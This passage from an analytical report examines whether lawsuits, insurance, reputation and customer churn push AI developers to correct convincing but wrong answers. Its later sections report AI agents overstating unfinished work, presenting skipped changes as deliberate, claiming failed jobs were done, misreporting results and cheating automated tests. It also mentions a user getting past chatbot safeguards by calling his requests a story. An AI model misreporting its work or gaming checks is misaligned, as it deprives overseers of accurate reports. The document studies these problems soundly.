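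Walters failed on both standards. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that accepting this argument would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they were, and noted that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently.

Starbuck has a stronger argument on actual malice because he says he told Google about earlier false statements. In December 2023 he posted about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned. His later letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs he is suing over. Adams held that Google's alleged failure to act on such notices could support a finding of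 malice. She was deciding only whether the claim could continue, so she assumed Starbuck's allegations were true.

This gives a formal report legal weight that a thumbs-down lacks. But it helps only with faults somebody has already identified, and a developer can respond with a narrow fix. In the Meta case, Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, apologised publicly in April 2025 and said that its earlier fix hadn't dealt with the underlying problem.

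It can also be hard to show what output other people received from a model. Google responded to the Starbuck suit, in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law, that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to produce something misleading. Starbuck's complaint relies partly on output from Google's AI saying that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams would not dismiss the number before seeing evidence, but a chatbot doesn't normally have access to such records, and the number may be fabricated too.

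### Product liability in the United States

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

US courts have not yet decided whether product liability law applies to what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia*, a federal judge let claims of defective design and inadequate warning proceed in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the judge left open whether the chatbot was a "product", and the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

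Product liability also misses most financial errors, because US courts generally don't use it to compensate people who have lost only money. The families' suits mostly allege that a chatbot encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, which is closer to sycophancy than to a factual mistake. OpenAI has even used accuracy as a defence. In *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), its spokesperson responded to a suit over a university shooting by saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources.

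Wan's case is closer to the errors at issue here. If her parents are right, GPT-4o gave her plausible medical advice that she couldn't tell was dangerous. Her neurologist, by contrast, told the *New York Times* that he wouldn't have considered taking her off the drug. *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say* (Field, 2026) reports a similar claim about a fatal combination of drugs. Both families sued after a death. Someone who followed equally bad advice but only felt unwell for a week probably wouldn't sue, and might not suspect the advice.

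### The EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while US courts have left open whether software is one. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and claimants don't have to prove carelessness.

The directive also makes it easier to get evidence from a developer. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can succeed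 by showing that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about obvious malfunctions does little to help with a convincing error, because a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose in a clear, confident paragraph appears to be working normally. The rule on technical complexity could help more, but the claimant still has to know that the dose was wrong.

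Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it was used exclusively for work, and damage to data unless it was used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It would therefore not cover Moffatt's fares or Wolf River's lost contracts, but Wan's parents could claim for a death like hers if they proved the rest of their case. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault-based claims about AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

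It is also unclear whether false advice counts as a defect in the software. A newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the paper it was printed on. The new directive's preamble keeps the rule that information is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information like the column, and a claimant could reply that the software produced it by malfunctioning.

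### What suits have revealed so far

A lawsuit can show whether a developer knew about a fault, which an outside audit of a model's answers can't. For errors that fooled raters, the most useful documents would be internal analyses of ratings, A/B tests and engagement. The state suits of October 2026 make such records relevant. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight attorneys general treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. These are still allegations, not findings, and the cases have only begun.

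So far the families' complaints rely heavily on conversations, which they can often get from the user's own account. Raine's parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the chatbot continued the conversation. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a commentary sympathetic to the family, also gives OpenAI's defence, which is that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got round its safeguards by claiming to be writing a story. If the parents' figures are right, the failure came after the monitoring had detected the danger.

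Such accounts can be disputed, as in the suits over the British Columbia shooting. The claimants allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overruled a safety team that wanted to alert the police about the user who later carried out the attack. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told NPR that the executive named in the suits had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Sworn testimony and internal messages might resolve the dispute, but only if the suits get that far.

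Courts can get records quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she filed. Families' wrongful death suits against OpenAI have moved far more slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that families were still in court in December.

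Even evidence that reaches a court may stay hidden. Part of the record in Walters's case was under seal from November 2024. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened it at the request of a New York University law clinic that had no stake in the dispute. Neither Walters nor OpenAI objected, but without the clinic's request the record might have stayed sealed. A settlement can also keep evidence hidden, because it usually ends the exchange of documents and the parties can agree to keep its terms private. *Garcia* and *Starbuck v. Meta* both ended in settlements.

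### Does the threat of liability make companies look for faults?

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find faults before anyone sues, and that reason is stronger when more of the harm leads to successful claims. Suppose $100,000 of testing would prevent $1 million of harm to users. If claimants would recover 20% of such losses, the tests save the developer $200,000 and are worth running. If they would recover only 5%, the tests save $50,000, and liability alone doesn't justify them. Subtle errors are probably more like the second case.

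Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding more than the loss. If one victim in 20 recovers anything, damages of 20 times the loss would restore the incentive. But US courts reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, and Walters couldn't seek them because he hadn't first asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Some evidence suggests that companies act when they face claims. OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after Raine's parents sued, and Character Technologies closed open-ended chat to minors while *Garcia* was pending. But both companies also faced heavy press coverage and political pressure, so the timing doesn't establish how much the lawsuits contributed. Both changes also restrict how young people can use a chatbot and wouldn't make its answers more accurate.

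In ruling for OpenAI, the judge relied on uncontradicted expert evidence that the company had worked hard to reduce hallucinations, which gives other developers a reason to do the same. She also relied on OpenAI's warnings, which take much less work. AEI's commentary welcomes the reliance on warnings as an incentive to be open about a product's problems. However, a general warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help a user find the wrong ones. Goldman adds that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

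Insurers could also press companies to look for faults, since they have to price the risk, but many have begun by excluding it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. A business whose policy has such an exclusion bears the excluded losses itself, which gives it more reason to test the AI it buys, though it may instead accept the risk without testing further.

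Specialist insurers require testing as a condition of cover. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system and then covers losses if it performs worse than expected. Like monitoring against an early baseline, this should give businesses a reason to watch for a decline in performance, but much less reason to look for an error that was there from the start. Insurers have not yet published evidence that their exclusions or conditions reduce the number of wrong answers.

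### How far liability reaches

Supporters of liability can point out that it brings errors to light where other feedback fails. Wan is unable to complain about the advice she received, and Wolf River's customers did not know they had been misled. In each case, someone with a large loss had a reason to reconstruct what the model had written. A single case can also affect many companies, because every business with a website chatbot now has reason to read *Moffatt*.

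But because lawsuits usually require a large loss, most errors never reach court. Suppose a model causes 20 severe injuries and 200,000 minor losses in a year, and that half of the severely injured people sue but only one in 100,000 of the others does. Courts would hear ten severe cases and two minor ones. The developer could fix every fault those cases exposed, and nearly all of the minor losses could still continue.

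Public enforcers could narrow this gap, because a state can often sue over misleading claims about a product without finding a customer who lost a lot. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", citing poor tax advice among their examples. But the suits mostly concern violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and children's data. California's suit of November 2026, described in tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, concerns an attack by OpenAI's experimental models on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that attack had already made headlines.

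Only the claim about reliability could cover ordinary wrong answers. To prove it, a state wouldn't have to trace each error to a victim, but it would need evidence of how often ChatGPT is wrong compared with what OpenAI told the public. Users' complaints can't show the error rate, so the states would need an audit of a representative sample of answers.

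## Do customers leave, and do reputations suffer, over subtle errors?

Few people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot will sue over it, but any of them can cancel a subscription or warn a colleague. If enough customers leave over wrong answers, the developer has a commercial reason to reduce them, even if nobody reports a particular fault. This pressure from churn, the rate at which customers stop using or paying for a product, depends on customers noticing the errors.

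### What customers can judge

*Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's 1970 distinction between "search qualities", which buyers can judge before they pay, such as the style of a dress, and "experience qualities", which they learn about only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Buyers influence experience qualities mainly by deciding whether to buy the same brand again.

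Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category of credence goods, with repair services as a typical example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a garage that replaces a whole engine when a small adjustment would have been enough. The car runs, so its owner can't tell that most of the work was unnecessary.

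*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists use "credence good" in two senses. In one, buyers can see how well the product worked but not whether it was the one they needed. In the other, quality is hard to judge even after purchase, as with tuna that the seller says was caught without harming dolphins. A convincing wrong answer is closer to the second sense, because the user may never learn it was wrong.

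A single AI answer can combine qualities of all these kinds.

| AI output | Visible at once | Usually learned through use | May stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Length and layout | Whether it runs | A wrong result for an unusual input |
| Summary of a contract | Clarity | Whether it covers the questions that come up | A missing exception that matters only in a dispute |
| Medical advice | Tone and detail | Whether the symptoms pass | Whether they would have passed anyway |
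| Advice about a quarrel | Sympathy | How the other person reacts | How they would have reacted to a different approach |

Customers can easily reward an AI developer for code that runs and for a pleasant tone, but they have much less basis for judging legal and medical content unless they have the expertise to check it.

### Two vendors and fifty tasks

Suppose one vendor's model errs in 2% of its answers and another's in 4%, and a customer runs 50 tasks and notices 30% of the errors. The customer can expect to notice 0.3 errors from the better vendor and 0.6 from the worse one. The chance of noticing none at all is

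better vendor: (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)^50 = 74%

worse vendor: (1 − 0.04 × 0.3)^50 = 55%

More than half of the worse vendor's customers therefore see a perfect record. Giving each vendor 50 tasks doesn't help a customer much. There is a 48% chance that the customer notices the same number of errors from both, a 36% chance that the better vendor looks better, and a 15% chance that the worse one does.

Customers can still collectively punish the worse vendor, even though hardly any of them have compared the two. If each vendor has 100,000 such customers, about 26,000 will notice at least one error from the better vendor and about 45,000 will notice one from the worse vendor. If a tenth of those people leave, the better vendor loses about 2,600 customers and the worse one loses about 4,500.

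The less accurate vendor loses customers only over errors they notice. If its error rate is 4% and customers notice 30% of its errors, it could reduce its losses to the better vendor's level by halving either number, since 2% × 30% equals 4% × 15%. Training that makes wrong answers more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, would therefore reduce churn just as training that improves accuracy would.

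### What pooling adds

Customers can learn more by pooling their experience through reviews or word of mouth. By the formula used earlier for audits, distinguishing a noticed-error rate of 0.6% from one of 1.2% takes about 3,900 tasks per vendor. Seventy-eight customers with 50 tasks each would have that many, and a large company might have that many alone. An independent benchmark would need only about 1,100 questions, because testers who already know the right answers can catch every error.

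Pooling reviews averages out luck, but it can't correct for errors that most customers miss. Suppose two vendors each complete 100,000 tasks, and the worse one makes 4,000 errors while the better one makes 2,000. If the worse vendor's errors are so fluent that customers notice only 10% of them, but customers notice 30% of the better vendor's, they would notice 400 errors from the worse vendor and 600 from the better one. Anyone who relied on their reviews would choose the worse vendor, and more reviews would increase their confidence in that choice.

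Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem if their questions resemble the customer's work, but rankings based on readers' votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, still have it.

Expert customers can also protect other people, because a developer usually sells the same model to everyone. Surgeons, by contrast, can treat expert patients differently from others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If a pharmacist finds a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer and the developer corrects it, patients who would never have noticed the error benefit too. But the pharmacist has to report the error, because just no longer using the chatbot for dosing questions doesn't help anyone else.

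### When accuracy doesn't affect the price

In Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, hidden quality can destroy a market altogether. Akerlof imagines used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't see the quality, so all cars sell at one price, *p*. Only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, which makes the average quality on offer *p*/2. To a buyer, that average car is worth

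1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. Lowering the price drives the best remaining cars out of the market, and no price produces a sale.

The market for AI hasn't collapsed, and it differs from Akerlof's used-car market. His sellers know how good their cars are, whereas a developer doesn't know which of its model's answers are wrong. Customers may also value the right answers enough to pay despite the wrong ones. But Akerlof also argued that when buyers judge sellers by the average of the whole market, most of the return on good quality goes to sellers as a group, and this does apply to AI. A developer that spends heavily on removing subtle errors may increase trust in all chatbots, including its competitors'.

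Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight AI model, which makes it possible to test whether their prices reflect hidden quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that such hosts differed substantially in accuracy, price and speed. For each combination of model and task, it measured how closely the hosts' ranking by price matched their other rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05), but more expensive hosts generally responded faster, with a correlation of −0.61 between price and response time. Some cheap hosts were as accurate as the best, while others were much less accurate.

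That is what one would expect if customers can time a response but can't see how often it is wrong, though speed may also cost more to provide. The result covers hosts of the same model, so it doesn't show whether more accurate models command higher prices. But customers who pay extra for a host in the hope of better answers will often be disappointed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) cautions that the public data customers might use to choose also support comparisons of cost and speed more directly than comparisons of answer quality.

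### Does reputation discipline sellers?

Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, but only if they know they have been let down, and they may blame a different company. For example, Deloitte, not OpenAI, gave the refund for the invented references in the Australian welfare report.

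Dulleck and colleagues tested reputation in an experiment with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers. A buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment but didn't know which, while the seller did know and could provide either. The researchers varied four conditions:

- **Liability:** the seller had to provide a treatment that was good enough.
- **Verifiability:** the seller had to charge for the treatment actually provided.
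- **Reputation:** buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- **Competition:** buyers could choose among several sellers.

Liability strongly affected how efficiently the market worked, while reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided too little treatment.

Those buyers could tell when a treatment had failed because they earned nothing from it. Reputation may work less well for people who believe a wrong answer than it did in the laboratory, because they don't know that anything has failed. But buyers in the experiment knew only how a seller had treated them, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from published reviews or benchmarks. The sellers also chose to shortchange people, whereas a developer doesn't choose its model's individual mistakes.

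Reputation helped more in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues summarise. Those experiments simulated experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after use. Sellers provided these goods more efficiently when they could build a reputation, and competition improved efficiency further. Reputation is therefore likely to put more pressure on developers over code that crashes than over poor medical advice.

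According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), markets for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after purchase, often work better than theory predicts, partly because experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. An AI developer may likewise fix errors that no customer would have noticed. The paper also describes liability as the only institution that reliably keeps such markets going, but says it is imperfectly enforced in practice.

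### Why customers switch

A developer can't tell from a cancelled subscription alone whether the customer objected to an error, the price, slow answers, the model's personality or the company's politics. To isolate the effect of accuracy, a researcher would need to compare models that differ mainly in accuracy, or find out what each departing customer had noticed.

*State of AI* (2026) offers some evidence that quality matters to customers. It analyzed 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Overall, demand was not very sensitive to price. Customers heavily used expensive models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series, and the study concludes that many will pay more for quality, capabilities or stability. Hobbyist use and automated development work tended to move to cheaper models.

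So customers do pay for better models, but a model can be better in ways that are easy to see. If an expensive model completes a programming task that a cheap one abandons, the customer can prefer it without detecting any subtle error. The usage figures don't show whether customers would pay more for a model that makes fewer of the mistakes they can't see.

Customers can also respond to a new model before they have time to learn how accurate it is. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024.

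Other customers stay because switching is hard. In posts collected for Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, people described learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their working methods around its output. Such users may put up with many errors before switching, and a new model would make unfamiliar ones.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users without warning. GPT-4o still had sycophancy problems after OpenAI withdrew the April update, and OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic.

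Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost immediately after GPT-5 launched, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a working method, and some suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others had lost something closer to a companion. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He called its sudden removal a mistake.

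Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," but others said GPT-5 was less creative or unreliable for complex professional work, and some of those complaints may have been about real errors.

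The posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Wu's later collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts up to March 2026, but it also contains only posts with the campaign's hashtag, which people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use. Both studies draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", or leaving, and "voice", or complaining in order to change things. The campaign is evidence of voice, but neither study shows how many customers cancelled.

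These users valued the model's warmth and familiarity and had learned to use it well, so their protest wasn't simply a demand for flattery. Still, their pressure brought back a model with a known tendency to tell people what they wanted to hear. They organised quickly because each of them could see that the model was gone. People who have received the same convincing wrong answer have no similar event to prompt them to organise.

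OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, despite continued protest. By then it was also harder for users to know which model had given them a good or bad answer. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT had confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, even if the user had selected a specific one.

### Distrust without departure

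People can distrust AI and still use it. Most of the developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using Cursor, although they had accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. This can be rational, because a tool that is often wrong can still be useful if its errors are easy to discard. But general distrust puts little pressure on any particular AI company, because customers who assume that all models make things up give the most accurate one little credit.

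Companies are also expanding their use of AI faster than they are reporting profits from it. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Hidden errors could be part of the reason, because mistakes and the work of fixing them can cancel out savings. But the figures would look the same if the agents were accurate and the firms had spent the savings on setup, passed them on to customers as lower prices, or not yet had time to benefit. Firms may also expand a tool because, like METR's developers, they misjudge how much time it saves. To measure the cost of errors, McKinsey would have to compare firms that use similar agents for similar work but have different error rates.

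### Competing on accuracy

Developers compete on accuracy, which suggests they expect customers to care about it. When OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Instant, it cited their lower rates of false claims, measured partly on prompts where users had flagged errors. Large customers that run their own acceptance tests can reward such improvements even if ordinary users can't notice them.

Nelson's theory helps explain which of these claims a customer should believe. He argues that buyers can trust an advertisement if believing it wouldn't increase first-time sales, or if the seller could make it true at no extra cost. They can trust "Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs" because a company that attracts people with upset stomachs may as well sell them a stomach remedy. They learn nothing from a claim to be the most soothing remedy, since the maker of the least soothing one has the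 same reason to make it. "Our model is the most accurate" resembles that claim, while "our model writes Python" is closer to the one about upset stomachs.

Nelson also argues that heavy advertising is a sign of quality, because brands that customers will buy again gain the most from being remembered. This argument works for canned tuna, but chatbot customers may come back because the answers are pleasant and seem right, so a large advertising budget may reflect how persuasive the model is.

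Published error rates are more informative than slogans, particularly if outsiders can repeat the test. A guarantee to pay customers for every proven error would be even more informative, because only a developer with an accurate model could afford to offer generous terms. But customers would still have to discover an error before they could claim for it.

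## Which errors does none of these channels reach?

Complaints, A/B tests, monitoring, lawsuits and lost customers can expose an error only if somebody sees a bad result and connects it with the model. In some kinds of work, nobody gets the chance to do this, so an error that fooled raters can persist for as long as the model is in use.

### Conditions that keep an error hidden

Some advice has no outcome that could prove it wrong. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. Bob's vote shows whether the persuasion worked. But if a chatbot misjudges which candidate would serve Bob's aims, he won't learn that from the election result.

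Other outcomes arrive too late to help correct the model that made the error. Suppose a model specifies too thin a layer of concrete over the steel in a seaside car park, and the steel takes 15 years to rust enough to crack the concrete. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after announcing it, so the developer will probably have replaced the model many times by the time the cracks appear.

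AI errors can also harm people who never chose the product, in amounts too small for them to notice. If a shop uses AI-written code that makes each page load a tenth of a second slower, ten million page views waste about 280 hours of visitors' time, but none of them loses enough to complain. Third parties can miss large harms too. Suppose a letting agent's AI summarizes an applicant's references and wrongly reports that they mention late rent. The agent picks another tenant and is satisfied with the tool, while the rejected applicant never sees the summary.

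A loss can look like a success if nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. A shop that prices its lamps at $20 on an AI's advice and sells 10,000 takes in $200,000. If it would have sold 9,000 at $25, the advice cost it $25,000 in revenue, but its accounts show only healthy sales. The shop could test both prices, but it has seen no reason to.

Finally, some AI work never reaches an outside customer. AI developers use agents to run experiments on their own models, and nobody outside the company can cancel, complain or sue over a faulty experiment. But the people who read the results are often experts, and if they notice an error, they can report it directly to those who train the model.

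### AI-run research as a test case

Research can meet most of these conditions at once, and mistaken negative results are particularly hard to discover. Suppose a laboratory has agents test 100 ideas, 20 of which would work. Their experiments are too small, so the agents recognise only half of the good ideas, and they also approve 5% of the bad ones. The laboratory adopts those ten good ideas and four bad ones, and its staff may discover the four mistakes when they use them. The other ten good ideas are among the 86 that the agents rejected, and nobody has a reason to test those again.

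In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

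One question was whether developers can break a model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by adjusting its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data, in settings where the right answers arrive late or never. A business faces this problem when it monitors an application without knowing the right answers.

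The agents did all the engineering, though the researchers had to fix a bug in the software that ran them. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers still failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought its results came from choices the agent had made after the fact. He objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits and that one of its measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected most strongly that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no internal signal could work. The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's outputs and beat two established methods on artificial data.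 But on real data the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A laboratory that believed the agent's negative conclusion might stop looking for a useful safeguard. It would then have no working detector to show that the conclusion was wrong.

### Would a less informed reader have accepted the papers?

No human experts reviewed the papers blind, so the evidence is only indirect. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. If the agents had shortened them, the outcome would have depended partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. However, those were ordinary submissions, and these two papers were worse than most. Both experts found the writing so dense that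 it was hard to tell what mattered, and a typical reviewer would probably have rejected the papers for that alone. Clearer writing would have removed this warning sign without improving the experiments.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it mostly returned "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than either expert's. It found many of the flaws the experts later considered decisive, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work.

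These rejections don't show that the AI reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A laboratory that wants to rely on such a reviewer would need to test it on good papers too.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. When the researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, they saw many of the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date.

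### Models that overstate what they have finished

Kirgis and colleagues otherwise found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The researchers found five cases in which helper agents misreported results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a worse experience with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that they often oversold unfinished work, especially on large tasks that software can't easily check. He once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed,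 and the model's summary presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility.

The models usually admitted such omissions when he asked directly. In another case, an AI used a script to set up some computers. The script reported errors, but the AI told him the job was done. It acknowledged the failure only after he had found that the machines didn't work. A user who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask the question that would reveal it.

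Greenblatt also used separate AI reviewers, which helped but were sometimes misled by the first model's account of its work. He found that their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better. He estimates that instructions and checks he designed for the purpose resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

These are one expert's impressions, and he says his unusually hard, highly automated tasks probably make the behaviour more common. They don't necessarily conflict with the results for Opus 4.8, a later model that was explicitly told to check its helpers. But other reports describe similar behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that current agents often cheat on automated tests of their work, and sometimes reason explicitly about how to fool the grader.

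### Does commercial pressure remove errors or hide them?

Researchers disagree about whether the market will correct such faults as models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong case that it often will. They argue that businesses will keep AI under control mainly because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They also argue that people will trust a system with major tasks only after it performs well on minor ones, so a system that misunderstands instructions will fail early.

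Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader in safety, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was set to close. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures. But car crashes are easy to see, and investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast this with social media, where it is very hard to attribute harm to a product and market forces have arguably been too weak. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media, and they call for regulation where companies can leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan likewise says that safety responds to "market and regulatory interventions".

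The essay is mostly about accidents and loss of control, so applying it to wrong answers goes beyond what it argues. A model whose errors nobody notices would pass the early tests meant to stop it.

Christiano is more pessimistic. He argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty, than goals they can't, such as increasing that person's knowledge. He expects people to notice and replace faulty measures at first, but thinks this will become too hard as systems grow more complex. For instance, a police force judged by the number of complaints could suppress complaints instead of solving the problems behind them. He thinks the same could happen inside an AI laboratory.

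Astral Codex Ten's recent essay *Nicholas Decker in Hell* makes a related objection through a parable. A captive reveals that he wants to escape, and his captor beats him for it and declares the problem solved. The question is whether AI errors are like random faults in an aeroplane, which engineers can remove one by one, or whether punishment shapes what a model reveals. But training that penalises only the errors people see is enough to produce convincing wrong answers, even if the model doesn't want anything.

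Neither Christiano nor Narayanan and Kapoor predict how the ratio of visible to hidden errors will change, but their arguments have different implications for it. Suppose a model makes 800 visible errors and 200 hidden ones on a fixed set of tasks, and each new release halves the visible errors. The table shows three possibilities after three releases.

| What happens to hidden errors | Visible | Hidden | Visible errors per hidden one |
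|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| They fall as fast as visible ones | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| They stay the same | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| They stay, and a tenth of the visible errors removed become hidden | 100 | 270 | 0.37 |

If buyers eventually pay for work that holds up, the result should move towards the second row, though hidden errors may fall later because their effects take time to appear. Christiano's argument points towards the last two rows. Complaints would fall by the same amount in all three cases, so a developer couldn't use them to tell which case it was in. Total errors also fall in all three, so users could be better off overall even as they miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

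The available data fit between the second and third rows. In Anthropic's coding tests, cheating by the Claude 4 models fell on both measures, but the classifier showed a larger drop than the hidden tests did. Potts and Sudhof's comparison of old and current chatbot answers also suggests that failures users don't notice have become rarer, though they are still the majority of failures.

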